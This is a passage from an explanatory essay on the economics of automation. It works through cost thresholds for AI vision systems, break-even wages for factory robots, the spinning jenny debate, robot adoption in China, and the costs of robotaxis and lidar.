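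The building cost can be spread over five yearly payments, the first due immediately. At a 5% discount rate, these are together worth 4.55 times one payment, so each payment is about $388,000. Maintenance brings the yearly total to roughly $630,000. A system has to replace at least that much labour every year to cover its costs, even before data and computing are included.

The study also tried a "bare-bones" case, in which data and computing are free and two engineers do the work part-time.

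| | Full project | Bare-bones |
|---|---|---|
| Building | $1,765,000 | $165,000 |
| Maintenance per year | $242,840 | $122,840 |
| Labour to replace per year | about $630,000 | about $159,000 |
| Bakers needed | about 220 | about 55 |
| Share of exposed pay worth automating | 23% | 49% |

The row for bakers extends the example of the small bakery, which spends 6% of its five bakers' pay, or $14,400 a year, on checking ingredients. That is $2,880 per baker, so the full project would cover its cost only in a firm with about 220 bakers. If the pay figure excludes benefits, adding them at the study's rate lowers the number to about 150.

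Few American firms are large enough to automate much of their vision work profitably. A company with 5,000 employees is bigger than 99.9% of US firms, yet it could profitably automate less than a tenth of that work. Even at a firm the size of Walmart, about 15% of vision tasks would not be worth automating. In the bare-bones case, half of exposed pay remains unprofitable to automate because the work is scattered across too many firms and occupations, in pieces too small for the savings to cover even two part-time engineers.

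The 23% figure rose no higher than 33% when Svanberg and colleagues reran the model with engineering at a fifth of the price, and separately with cheaper data and lower accuracy requirements. The engineering test matters because the model relies on one IBM project, and IBM's engineers account for about four-fifths of the building cost.

### Why large price cuts add few tasks

Vision tasks involve such different amounts of labour that some would not justify a system costing $1,000, while others would justify one costing more than $100 million. Halving a system's price makes it worthwhile for additional tasks whose labour is worth between half the old price and the full old price, which is a small part of that range.

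In the study's model, doubling a system's value has the same effect as halving its cost, and raises the share worth automating only from 23% to 30%. If each further halving also adds about seven percentage points, four halvings bring the share to 51%. This agrees with the study's projection that half of vision tasks would qualify by 2026 if costs halved every year from 2022. If costs fall 10% a year, a halving takes more than six years, and the projected share is still below half in 2042.

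The steady gain per halving depends on tasks being spread evenly across the range. Pomfret found a different pattern in Ontario, where many farms were of similar size. Once the threshold approached that size, changes in wages or acreage had a large effect, though they had made little difference before. A forecaster who knows that many buyers are of similar size should therefore expect adoption to come in a burst.

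How much a system's total cost falls also depends on which parts get cheaper. Computing has become cheaper quickly, but the study allows only $240 a year for the computing the small bakery would need to run the camera system. Making that computing free would barely reduce the system's total cost.

### One system for many firms

If one company builds a system and sells its use to others, the customers share the fixed cost, much as farmers shared a reaper. Software is easier to share, because a reaper can cut only one field at a time. Svanberg and colleagues estimate that if a single system did each task for the whole country, tasks accounting for 88% of exposed pay would be worth automating. Most of that gain is available even if each system serves only one industry.

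But someone still has to bring the customers together. Svanberg and colleagues cite a 20% success rate for sales attempts in business software, and they doubt that any one supplier could win more than a fraction of a market. Firms may refuse to provide the images needed to train a shared system. A system may also fail to transfer between jobs that O\*NET groups under one task. One that finds broken bones in X-rays, for example, may be useless for finding cancer in ultrasound scans. In the study's simulations, substantial automation came within a decade when the reach of shared systems grew by 20% a year, but took decades when it grew by 5% a year.

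The 88% also assumes competitive prices, as Brookings notes. High fixed costs tend to leave a market with one supplier, which could charge just under the wage. Firms would still switch to the machine but would save little, as with Acemoglu and Restrepo's so-so technologies.

### Automating part of a task

Svanberg and colleagues treat automation as all or nothing, while Li and colleagues, a group with several of the same members, allow for partial automation. They surveyed 3,778 people familiar with the occupations involved. Each firm in their model chooses how accurate a system to buy, and the model converts a system's accuracy into a share of labour saved:

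(*U* − *A*) / (*U* − *Q*)

*U* is the uncertainty about the right answer before anyone looks at the image, *A* is what remains after the AI has processed it, and *Q* is what remains after a person has done the job acceptably. Uncertainty is measured as *entropy*, a quantity from information theory that grows with the number of likely answers. For ten equally likely categories it is 2.3. If acceptable work reduces it to 0.2 and the AI alone reduces it to 0.6, the AI achieves 1.7 of the 2.1 reduction needed, so it saves 81% of the labour.

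Li and colleagues trained a vision model in 80 different configurations to find out what accuracy costs. When sorting images into two categories, a small system saved 80% of the labour, and one with four times the data and a hundred times the training computation saved 91%. For a firm that spends $1 million a year on such work, the larger system is worth buying only if it costs less than about $107,000 a year more than the small one. With 500 categories, the larger system raised the saving from 35% to 75%, so a firm with harder work has more reason to pay for it.

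When each firm builds its own systems, 10.8% of exposed pay is worth automating. Only 2.4 points of this come from tasks the AI takes over completely, and the other 8.4 come from partial automation. Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation will often be the cheapest arrangement even in the long run. But full automation predominates in their results for a single system serving the whole economy, where 99.6% of exposed pay would be worth automating and full automation would account for 95.8 points of that. This is because enough customers would share the cost to make even the last few points of accuracy cheap.

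The estimate of labour saved may be too high. Li and colleagues assume that a person's working time shrinks in proportion to the uncertainty left to resolve, and support this with experiments on reaction times and reading. But a radiologist who receives a short list of likely diagnoses still has to look at the scan, and the model includes no separate cost for that. In GDPval, checking alone came to 24% of the human cost. Adding a similar cost to the model would remove much of the benefit of partial automation.

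The 23% and the 11% measure different things, so they don't show that automation became less attractive between 2024 and 2026. Suppose a firm spends $1 million a year on a task, and half of the work is visual. Svanberg and colleagues count the whole $1 million if a full replacement costs less than that, and nothing otherwise. Li and colleagues look only at the $500,000 of visual work, and if the best system saves 80% of it, they count $400,000. Their systems also have smaller labour savings to cover their cost, because people still do the other half of the task.

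The required accuracy also differs. Li and colleagues asked for the typical error rate of current workers, while the earlier survey used the highest tolerable rate. Typical workers presumably make fewer mistakes than the worst workers an employer would keep, so a system has to be more accurate, and cost more, to replace them fully.

### What general-purpose models change

Li and colleagues carried out their survey in late 2023 and took their prices for engineers, data and computing from the earlier study. Their 11% figure is therefore weak evidence about costs today, and it does not show whether the projection for 2026 came true.

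As a rough test, if the annual engineering bill of $630,000 had halved every year from 2022, it would be about $39,000 by 2026, a sixteenth of its starting level. At the rates the study uses for a firm's own engineers, that would pay for one engineer for one day a week.

Whether a day a week is enough depends on how much a firm has to customise. Svanberg and colleagues assumed that firms would start from a general model, and estimated the cost of specialising it. They doubted that general models would make this step unnecessary, and gave the example of a manufacturer that wanted to identify its own spare parts from customers' photographs. No outside developer would have had enough pictures of those parts. Since then, general-purpose models that accept images and written instructions have become widely available. For a job like spotting mouldy fruit, a description may now replace thousands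 of labelled photographs, and one day a week looks realistic. The spare-parts manufacturer may still have to collect pictures and train a system. No good estimate exists of how many tasks still need custom training, so the projection of one half for 2026 is plausible but unconfirmed.

A general model replaces a large fixed cost with a fee for each use, which changes who should build their own system. Suppose a person inspects parts for 10 cents each. A general model costs 2 cents a part, plus $10,000 a year to set up and maintain, while a custom system costs $630,000 a year and almost nothing per part.

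| Parts inspected per year | Cheapest option |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 125,000 | A person |
| 125,000 to 31 million | The general model |
| More than 31 million | A custom system |

The custom system would be worth building at 6.3 million parts a year without the general model. The general model raises the required volume fivefold, because the best alternative becomes a machine at about 2 cents instead of a worker at 10 cents.

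A firm has some fixed costs whichever model it uses. It has to install cameras, connect the model to its other software and test it on its own cases. Brookings calls this work the "last mile" and argues that ready-made models do not remove the need for it.

The small bakery could spend up to about $65,000 over five years before losing money. A camera that cost $5,000 to install and $300 a month to run would come to about $21,000, so on these figures the bakery should now buy one. But the time saved is 30% of one job, split among five people, and the bakery gains nothing unless it can cut their hours or give them other work. Even the 30% is uncertain, because the study based each task's share of a job on O\*NET's importance ratings instead of timing the bakers.

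## Choosing the right wage: robot arms where labour is cheap

Most of a factory robot's cost is fixed. Before the robot starts work, the factory has to pay for the arm, the gripper, the safety fence and the engineers who set them up. Most of this costs about as much in a poor country as in a rich one, but wages differ far more, so a robot that pays for itself within two years in a high-wage factory may never do so in a low-wage one.

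### What a robot costs per year

Suppose a *robot cell*, meaning an arm and everything installed around it, costs $100,000 and lasts eight years. Upkeep is $10,000 a year, and the firm could earn 8% on its money elsewhere. These numbers are illustrative. The yearly payment that recovers a price *P* over *n* years at an interest rate *i* is

*P* × *i* / (1 − (1 + *i*)^(−*n*))

For this cell the payment is about $17,400, and upkeep brings the yearly cost to $27,400.

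If the cell does one person's work on each of two shifts, and each person costs $45,000 a year, it replaces $90,000 of labour a year and the cost ratio is 0.30. Where each person costs $6,000 a year, the same cell replaces $12,000 of labour and the ratio is 2.3.

Factory managers often calculate a payback period instead, dividing the cell's price by the yearly saving after upkeep. The cell pays for itself in 15 months at the higher wage, but would take 50 years at the lower one, which is longer than its eight-year working life.

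The task-model inequality then gives the break-even wage, counted here as yearly pay:

break-even pay = yearly cost of the cell / (shifts × workers replaced per shift)

| Case | Yearly cost | Workers replaced | Break-even pay per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shift | $27,400 | 1 | $27,400 |
| Two shifts | $27,400 | 2 | $13,700 |
| Three shifts | $27,400 | 3 | $9,100 |
| Two shifts, half a worker's speed | $27,400 | 1 | $27,400 |
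| Two shifts, twice a worker's speed | $27,400 | 4 | $6,900 |
| Two shifts, cell costs $200,000 | $44,800 | 2 | $22,400 |
| Two shifts, cell costs $50,000 | $18,700 | 2 | $9,400 |
| Three shifts, twice a worker's speed | $27,400 | 6 | $4,600 |

The robot is cheaper than the $45,000 worker in every row, but cheaper than the $6,000 worker only in the last row, where it is twice as fast and runs all night. The extra speed and hours help only if the factory can sell everything the robot makes.

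A cheaper arm would lower the break-even pay only modestly. Digital Watch's *Robotics industry sets out key trends for 2026* puts the market for industrial robot installations at $16.7 billion. Factories install around 600,000 robots a year, so the average is roughly $30,000 per robot, probably excluding most of the engineering around it. If the arm accounted for $30,000 of the $100,000 cell, a free arm would lower the two-shift break-even pay from $13,700 to $11,100.

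Borrowing is often more expensive where labour is cheap. At 15% interest instead of 8%, the two-shift break-even pay rises to $16,100.

### Which human cost to use

The robot's cost should be compared with everything the employer would stop paying, which includes payroll taxes, insurance and paid leave as well as the wage. A worker who earns $11,000 and costs another $3,500 in benefits and taxes is more expensive than the two-shift robot, but would seem cheaper if only the wage were counted.

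Pay may also change during the robot's life. If the firm expects pay to rise 10% a year for eight years, the two-shift cell breaks even at a first-year cost of about $10,000 per worker instead of $13,700. A forecaster who uses this year's pay in a fast-growing economy will therefore predict cost parity too late.

The best alternative to the robot may be a worker in another country. Suppose a factory pays two local workers $45,000 a year each, and a supplier abroad could do the same work with two workers at $6,000 each. If freight and tariffs add $10,000 a year, the foreign work costs $22,000. The robot costs far less than the local workers, but the factory should still buy from abroad. If freight and tariffs rose to $20,000, the robot would become the cheapest option, even though neither the robot nor anyone's wage had changed.

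Turnover adds to the cost of labour too. If each departure costs $1,000 in recruitment and training, and workers stay six months on average, a $6,000-a-year job costs the employer $8,000 a year.

Labour shortages can matter more. RoboticsTomorrow's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* describes existing staff covering extra shifts when jobs stay unfilled. Overtime at time and a half raises the wage for those hours by 50%. If nobody will take the work at all, the threshold becomes the profit the factory loses by leaving it undone.

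### The spinning jenny

The best-known historical argument about cheap labour and machines concerns the spinning jenny, a hand-operated machine that let one person spin many threads at once. James Hargreaves invented it in Lancashire in the 1760s. By 1788 Britain reportedly had 20,070 jennies, while France had about 900 in 1790, nearly all in factories with state support. The French knew about the machine, since a government inspector had obtained one in 1771 and promoted it.

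Allen (2007), in *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature*, argued that French spinners had no reason to buy it. Allen calculated the rate of return *r* on a jenny from

*J* = the sum, for *t* = 1 to *n*, of (*w* × *S* − *m*) / (1 + *r*)^*t*

*J* is the price of the jenny, *w* is a spinner's daily wage, *S* is the number of working days the jenny saves each year, *m* is its yearly maintenance cost and *n* is its working life, which is ten years. In Allen's central case, a spinner works the equivalent of 100 full days a year and the jenny triples output per hour, so it saves about 67 days a year.

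In England the spinning jenny cost 840 pence and a spinner earned 6.25 pence a day, so after maintenance the machine saved 333 pence a year, a return of 38%. In France it cost 2,800 sous and a spinner earned 9 sous a day, so it saved 320 sous a year, a return of 2.5%. Other investments paid about 15%. For India, Allen estimated a return of −5.2%, based on guesses for the machine's price and women's wages. Allen concluded that nobody outside Britain had reason to invent the jenny either, because it made no sense to pay to develop a machine that would lose money.

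Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese (2011), in *The Spinning Jenny and the Industrial Revolution*, found a weakness in Allen's calculation. He assumed that spinners would make only as much yarn as before and so use the new machine only 33 days a year. Gragnolati and colleagues kept his prices and wages but assumed that spinners went on working 100 days a year and sold three times as much yarn.

| | England | France |
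|---|---|---|
| Price of a jenny, in days of a spinner's pay | 134 | 311 |
| Return if output stays the same | 38% | 2.5% |
| Return if working time stays the same | 138.8% | 53.5% |

A spinning jenny that was kept busy was profitable in both England and France. Allen replied in *The Spinning Jenny* (2011) that the return was still much higher in England. That is true, but a 53.5% return should have been enough for a French spinner to buy one. The disagreement is about utilisation, which has the same effect here as the number of shifts in the robot example. Gragnolati and colleagues later proposed in *The Spinning Jenny and the Guillotine* that labour-saving machines were profitable only where sales grew enough to cover their upfront cost, and that for some time only England had such a market. On this account, French spinners sold too little to justify buying the machine.

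Other historians dispute the wages. Humphries and Schneider (2019), in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, collected more than 2,500 observations of British spinners' earnings. Most spinners produced less than half a pound of yarn a day, though commentators had claimed a full pound, and their pay was low and did not rise sharply before the jenny appeared. Halving only the English wage in Allen's formula cuts the return from 38% to about 8%, which is too low to justify buying the machine.

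Allen objected that many of these spinners worked part-time or in workhouses and charity schools, and so were unusually unproductive. In *Losing the Thread*, Humphries and Schneider answered that such people were part of the workforce, and added over 1,500 observations. They also pointed out that merchants paid by the pound, so a slow spinner cost them no more than a fast one. The price per pound is therefore the deployment threshold for a merchant deciding whether to mechanise, and Humphries and Schneider found that its trend did not explain the jenny either.

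Wages may not have been the main influence within England. *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2023) compared English counties and found that industry grew where wages had started low but mechanical skills were high. Skilled mechanics make machines cheaper to build, install and repair, so a cheap-labour area that has them can still have a low cost ratio. Allen's formula is still a good way to compare places, but the evidence does not establish that high wages explain why the jenny spread in England and not in France.

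### Minimum wages and ageing workforces

Modern records allow a better test, because researchers can compare similar firms that face different wages. In *Labor Costs and the Adoption of Robots in China*, Fan, Hu and Tang used customs records to identify Chinese firms that imported robots. They compared neighbouring cities on opposite sides of a provincial border, where minimum wages differed but much else was presumably alike. Between 2008 and 2012, a 10% higher minimum wage raised the probability that a firm adopted robots by 0.11 percentage points. This was a large proportional increase, because the average probability was only 0.19%.

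The study found almost no effect for 2004 to 2007. A threshold would produce this pattern, because a rise in wages has little effect until the costs of labour and the machine are close, as with the reaper in Ontario. Robots' abilities and prices also changed over those years, so wages may not fully explain the pattern.

*The cause and consequence of robot adoption in China* (Freeman, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also found that minimum wages encouraged firms to import robots between 2001 and 2012, especially large firms and those with a lot of routine work. An earlier version, Freeman (2020), estimated that one robot replaced about 15 workers. If that applied to the $100,000 cell, it would break even at about $1,800 a worker, and wages would hardly ever be low enough to make workers cheaper than the robot. But the estimate comes from a statistical model of firms' output, not a count of the jobs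 each robot took over. The firms that bought robots probably also had the work best suited to robots, and their total employment rose.

In the United States, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared manufacturers on either side of state borders, using records from 1992 to 2021. *Minimum wage hikes and robots* (2026) reports that a 10% higher minimum wage raised robot adoption by about 8% relative to the average. The effect in China was more than half the average, but average adoption there was so close to zero that the two percentages are hard to compare. Both studies support the idea that wages influence robot purchases, but neither gives the wage at which a particular robot becomes worth buying.

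A shortage of suitable workers raises labour costs even without a change in the law. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, argue that ageing makes factory workers scarcer, because people over about 55 tend to leave manual production work. They measured ageing as the rise in the ratio of workers over 56 to those aged 21 to 55, and compared it with the growth in robots between 1993 and 2014 across 60 countries, according to MIT News. Ageing alone accounted for about 35% of the variation in robot adoption. A rise of 10 percentage points in the ratio was associated with 1.6 more robots per thousand workers, compared with an average increase of three.

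Robots might affect who migrates to a country, and so its age structure. To rule this out, Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted ageing from past birth rates and got similar results. They also found that ageing had no such effect on the adoption of computers or manual machine tools, which suggests that ageing countries were replacing production workers and not just buying more equipment in general.

This helps explain why the United States, despite its high wages, had only 8.4 robots per thousand industrial workers in 2014, while Germany had 17.1 and South Korea 19.7. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that the gap with Germany would halve if the two countries had aged alike. A country's average wage is therefore a poor measure of the cost of finding someone to do a particular factory job.

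### Shoes and clothes

Robots have made little progress in clothing and footwear factories, which employ many people at low wages. This is partly because of cost and partly because of the machines' limits.

Adidas opened two highly automated shoe plants, called Speedfactories, in Ansbach, Germany, and near Atlanta in the United States. It wanted to get new designs to nearby customers faster than its Asian suppliers could. In November 2019 it said it would close both plants and move some of their technology to suppliers in Asia.

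Adidas already bought nearly all its shoes from Asia, so the Speedfactories had to compete with Asian labour, not German or American labour. Each was supposed to make about half a million pairs a year. If labour in Asia costs, say, $3 a pair, a plant with no workers would save $1.5 million a year. That saving, plus whatever faster delivery was worth, had to pay for a factory in a rich country.

But the plants also made only a narrow range of shoes, mainly running shoes with knitted uppers. They could not make a leather shoe with a rubber sole, because its parts have to be joined differently. Higher Asian wages would not have changed this. The transfer to Asia suggests that some of the machinery was useful, and that it was worth more in factories that already had suppliers, large orders and people to do the remaining work.

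Sewing is harder for machines than shoemaking. A car door keeps its shape when a robot picks it up, but cloth folds, stretches and slips. In 2016 the inventor Jonathan Zornow demonstrated Sewbo, a method that stiffened the cloth with a water-soluble plastic so that an ordinary robot arm could sew a T-shirt. A wash then removed the plastic. SoftWear Automation, a company in Atlanta, instead used cameras to track the fabric as it moved. Both methods worked in demonstrations, but people still sew most clothes.

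It is easier to tell whether cost or ability is the obstacle to automation when labour is expensive and the firm cannot buy from abroad. Military uniforms in the United States come close to meeting these conditions, because the law generally requires the armed forces to buy American-made clothing. Manufacturers pay American wages yet still rely on people at sewing machines, so cheap foreign labour can't be the main obstacle for work like this. Either the robots cannot do enough of the sewing reliably, or preparing cloth and correcting mistakes costs more than even an American wage.

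Recent sales show little sign of a breakthrough. Popa (2026) reports in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* that robot installations in China's textile industry fell 92% in 2025. The fall is only weak evidence about sewing robots, because a few large orders can sway the total in a small market and making textiles involves much more than sewing.

### Why China installs the most robots

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, counted a record 603,000 new industrial robots worldwide in 2025, according to Popa. The table's figures for China come from Popa, and those for other countries come from 李 (2026), *国际机器人联合会：中国蝉联全球工业机器人最大市场*.

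| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | about 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,200 | −19% |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% |

China installed about nine times as many robots as the United States, although its factory workers earn much less, so high wages alone don't explain where robots are installed.

China buys many robots partly because it has so many factory workers, and it would do so even if each factory bought few. Regions rank differently by robots per worker. *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas* (Demaitre, 2026) gives 267 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees in Western Europe in 2024, 204 in North America and 131 in Asia. The Asian average covers countries as different as South Korea and India, so it does not show how intensively China uses robots, but it suggests that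 total sales are not a reliable measure of automation.

Chinese wages also need only exceed the break-even pay, which several things have lowered. Suppose a cheaper domestic arm cuts the cost of a cell to $70,000, and the government refunds a fifth of it. With upkeep still at $10,000 and three shifts a day, the cell breaks even at about $6,600 a worker, less than half the $13,700 in the original two-shift example. The cell can therefore be cheaper than workers who earn a small fraction of an American wage.

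Each part of this example has some basis in China's market. Chinese brands supplied 57% of the robots installed there in 2024, up from about 28% over the past decade, according to IntelliNews' *China installs more industrial robots than rest of world combined*. Their share slipped to 55% in 2025 because foreign suppliers' sales grew faster, so buyers care about more than price.

Large production runs help keep robots busy. Makers of electronics, cars, metal products and machinery bought 254,000 of the 354,000 robots, and many of them make the same parts in huge numbers. Labour is also becoming harder to find. The IFR expects the Chinese market to grow by 5% to 10% a year until 2029, and Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) mentions demographic change and labour shortages among the reasons.

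China's government has supported robots with subsidies and a national strategy, and IFR president Jane Heffner credits this support for the country's success in modernising its industry. Heffner is also an executive at a robot maker, and the sales figures alone can't separate the effect of policy from that of wages, prices and scale. A subsidy lowers what the buyer pays but not what the robot costs to build and install. Some of China's robots may therefore cost more than the workers they replace once the government's share is included, so their purchase doesn't prove that robots would be as cheap as workers in a country without subsidies.

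## Costing a machine in the field: lidar and robotaxis

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives with nobody at the wheel. Like a factory robot, it costs a lot before it does any work, and it replaces somebody paid by the hour. But it earns nothing on many of its miles, because it has to drive to each passenger and reposition between rides. Its cost per successful task is therefore its cost per mile driven with a paying passenger.

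### The cost of a paid mile

That cost is

*P* / (*u* × *D*) + (*v* + *Y* / *M*) / *u*

*P* is the price of the car with its sensors and computer, *D* is the miles it drives in its life, and *u* is the share of those miles with a paying passenger. The cost per mile of consumables such as electricity is *v*. *Y* is the yearly cost per car of things like insurance, and *M* is the miles the car drives in a year.

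The table applies this to a robotaxi and an ordinary taxi. The taxi's driver costs $25 an hour and covers 20 miles an hour. Each car drives 50,000 miles a year for six years, half of them without a passenger.

| Cost, in cents per mile driven | Robotaxi | Taxi with a driver |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ($40,000) | 13 | 13 |
| Sensors and computer ($20,000) | 7 | 0 |
| Energy | 7 | 7 |
| Maintenance and tyres | 8 | 8 |
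| Cleaning and charging staff ($10,000 a year) | 20 | 0 |
| Insurance ($8,000 a year) | 16 | 16 |
| Remote staff | 7 | 0 |
| Mapping and local operations ($10,000 a year) | 20 | 0 |
| Driver | 0 | 125 |
| **Total per mile driven** | **98** | **169** |
| **Total per paid mile** | **196** | **338** |

The robotaxi's cost ratio is 0.58. Interest at 8% would add about six cents per mile driven to the robotaxi's cost and four cents to the taxi's, which would hardly change the comparison.

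The mileage is close to that of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (El Español, 2026) reports 50 million driverless miles a quarter, and *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports a fleet of 4,000 cars, so each car drives about 50,000 miles a year. The sensor price and the share of empty miles are also based on reports about Waymo. The other amounts are illustrative, and a real operator's could be quite different.

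The driver accounts for about three-quarters of the taxi's cost. A robotaxi saves only part of that, because the operator has to pay someone else to clean and charge the car, jobs that a taxi driver does between fares. Cheaper insurance could add to the saving. Waymo reports 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 127 million miles, according to Electrek's *Waymo begins fully autonomous ops with 6th-gen Driver, targets 1M weekly rides*. If a record like this halved the insurance bill, the saving of eight cents a mile would more than pay for the sensors and computer.

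### Empty miles

California requires robotaxi companies to report their driving. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports from these records that Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in the state in the third quarter of 2026 and gave 4.08 million rides, averaging 4.25 miles each. No rider was aboard for 47.9% of the miles, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter.

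At 98 cents per mile driven, that change raises the cost of a paid mile from $1.66 to $1.88. The 22-cent increase is larger than the total cost of the sensors and computer, about 13 cents per paid mile. A company could therefore lose more by sending out too many cars than it would save if its sensors were free.

Miles driven rose 18% in the quarter while rides fell 3%. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown ahead of demand, that Waymo may have been using cars to prepare for new areas, or that the cars may have been badly distributed after Waymo suspended freeway driving for more than two months. Some of the empty miles may therefore be temporary. The share of miles driven with a rider had earlier risen from 45% to about 58% as the service matured.

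The cars are otherwise busy. In *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*, Herger (2026) cites Bloomberg's count of more than 1,200 Waymo cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles. If there were 2,100 cars in California, each would have averaged about 21 rides a day and driven at a rate of about 63,000 miles a year.

### Remote staff

Robotaxis still need human help. When a Waymo car stops because its software can't determine what to do, a remote worker can help. The California records list 161,824 such stops in the third quarter, or 4.9 per thousand miles. The rate was the same in the previous quarter, so Hubbard concludes that the need for help grows with miles driven, including miles driven without passengers.

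If each stop takes five minutes of a worker's time and the worker costs $40 an hour, the stops cost 1.6 cents per mile, and about six workers would be busy at any moment across the state. Workers also have to be on duty when nothing is happening. If they are busy only a quarter of the time, the cost rises to about 6.5 cents per mile, which the table rounds up to seven. Even then, each worker on duty would cover more than 80 cars.

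Remote staff would cost much more if each worker had to watch a few cars continuously. Staffing one desk around the clock at $40 an hour costs about $350,000 a year. With one desk for every five cars, remote staff would cost $1.40 per mile driven, more than the taxi driver. Each desk has to serve at least nine cars for the robotaxi to cost less than the taxi.

Remote supervision was central to an academic model of robotaxi costs that Ashley Nunes and Kristen Hernandez published in 2020. They concluded that a robotaxi ride in San Francisco would cost more per mile than owning a car, partly because people would still have to oversee the cars and partly because the cars would drive so many miles empty. Their assumption about oversight now looks too pessimistic for Waymo, if the number of stops is a fair guide to how much help its cars need, but their assumption about empty miles has held up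 well.

Their choice of alternative also matters. A car owner drives without pay and is in the car for almost every mile. A $40,000 car that lasts 120,000 miles costs 33 cents a mile to buy, and energy, upkeep and insurance might bring the total to about 65 cents. The robotaxi in the table costs three times as much per mile, so it can be far cheaper than a taxi without giving car owners a reason to sell their cars.

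### What lidar has cost

Lidar is the best-known hardware cost of a robotaxi. In 2007 the American company Velodyne introduced a 64-beam lidar that spun on the roof and recorded over a million distances a second. Google used it on its early self-driving cars. Mobility Engineering Tech's *Lower-Cost Lidar Is Key to Self-Driving Future*, written in 2015, gives its price as about $80,000, though other accounts give $75,000. Velodyne also sold a 32-beam lidar for about $40,000 and a 16-beam one for $8,000. It had sold only about a thousand lidars in all, and its sales director blamed the high price on the manual labour needed to build them. He said car companies wanted to pay between $100 and $200.

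A decade later the Chinese manufacturer Hesai offered its ATX lidar for $200, according to KrASIA's *China LiDAR maker Hesai looks to prove Musk wrong with USD 200 model*. That is one 400th of the price of Velodyne's lidar, but the ATX covers only 120 degrees, so a car would need at least three to match the Velodyne's all-round view. The ATX is better in other ways. It can detect a dark object 230 metres away, while Velodyne's unit picked out detail at 100 metres.

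China Insights Consultancy's *Industry Report on Global LiDAR Industry* (2025) describes the same division across the market. Robotaxis and other robots generally use spinning lidars, which are large and expensive but scan in all directions. Ordinary cars with driver-assistance features use smaller types in which only a mirror moves.

Hesai's accounts are a better guide to what buyers pay than a list price. The averages below are revenue divided by the number of lidars shipped. The 2022 figure uses revenue from Hesai's *2025 Annual Report* and a shipment count of just over 80,400 that Hesai published separately. The last figure comes from Hesai's *内幕消息截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026).

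| Period | Lidars shipped | Average revenue per lidar |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 80,400 | about $2,200 |
| 2024 | 501,889 | about $570 |
| 2025 | 1,620,406 | $267 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 729,673 | $199 |

The yearly averages are slightly too high because they include some revenue from services and other products. The average is similar for a second manufacturer, RoboSense (2026), which reported about 1.94 billion yuan of revenue and 912,000 lidars for 2025, or roughly $300 per lidar.

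The average fell by about 91% in under four years, partly because Hesai sold more of its simpler models. But its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 42.6% in 2024 and 41.0% in the third quarter of 2026. Production costs must therefore have fallen almost as fast as prices, so Hesai was not simply selling at a loss to win customers.

The average also covers large price differences between buyers. Hesai's finance chief said robotics-related products brought in more than half of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 (刘, 2026, *第三季度营收同比增长34.3%，激光雷达出货量同比增长超六成*). Driver-assistance lidars therefore brought in less than half, or under $125 each, which is near the bottom of the price range car companies had asked Velodyne for. Excluding revenue from Hesai's newer businesses, robotics lidars averaged at least $700. That category includes cheap sensors for lawn mowers,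 so the robotaxi models probably cost much more. Hesai says robotaxi customers are less sensitive to cost because they put performance and quality first.

Anyone writing about "the price of lidar" can easily mix up these markets. KrASIA describes lidars as typically costing over $10,000 in 2025, when Hesai's average price was $267. The higher figure may be right for some specialised sensors, but most buyers paid far less.

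### Whether lidar held robotaxis back

Spread over 300,000 miles, an $80,000 lidar costs 27 cents a mile. Adding it to the robotaxi in the table raises the cost from 98 cents to $1.25 per mile driven, compared with $1.69 for the taxi. A busy robotaxi with even the most expensive early lidar would therefore still have been cheaper than a taxi, provided it needed no one in the driver's seat.

Companies testing self-driving cars have for years employed *safety drivers*, who watch the road and take over if the software makes a mistake. If the robotaxi in the table needed one at $25 an hour, it would cost $2.16 per mile driven, even without remote staff. Free sensors and a free computer would save only seven cents of that. Whatever the price of lidar, the robotaxi would remain more expensive than a taxi until the software was reliable enough to drive without a safety driver.

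The history of lidar prices fits this explanation. In January 2017, John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said the company had already cut the cost of its own lidar by more than 90% from $75,000. Yet in 2022 the world had only about 3,500 highly autonomous vehicles in testing or use, according to TTNews' *Lidar Sensor Price Plunge Leads to Orders From GM, Volkswagen*. If cost had been the main obstacle, a large commercial fleet should have followed soon after Waymo's reduction.

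TTNews also reports an estimate by the research firm BloombergNEF that American robotaxis then carried $35,000 to $100,000 worth of lidar each. That is hard to reconcile with Krafcik's claim, though a robotaxi has several lidars and BloombergNEF's figure was an outside estimate. Even $100,000 of lidar adds only 33 cents a mile over 300,000 miles.

Expensive sensors do matter if the cars are driven little. A test car that drives 10,000 miles a year for six years would spread an $80,000 lidar over 60,000 miles, at $1.33 a mile. The robotaxi's advantage in the table is 71 cents per mile driven, so the sensor would have to last about 113,000 miles to pay for itself. If early hand-built units wore out sooner, or if fleets stayed small and idle, lidar would have been a real obstacle.

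The price of lidar also matters where drivers are cheap. If a driver costs $5 an hour instead of $25, the wage comes to 25 cents per mile driven, slightly less than the $80,000 lidar costs per mile. This may be one reason Chinese robotaxi companies moved to cheaper sensors early. TTNews reports that in 2022 the latest systems from Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide used only the smaller types of lidar, while their American rivals still preferred spinning ones.

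Lidar's price was a much bigger obstacle for private cars than for robotaxis. Over a life of 120,000 miles, an $80,000 lidar adds 67 cents a mile, roughly doubling the cost of owning the car, and a private car has no driver's wage to save. A $200 lidar adds less than a fifth of a cent a mile. Driver-assistance lidar became a mass product only after the price fell, and Hesai alone shipped 1.38 million units in 2025.

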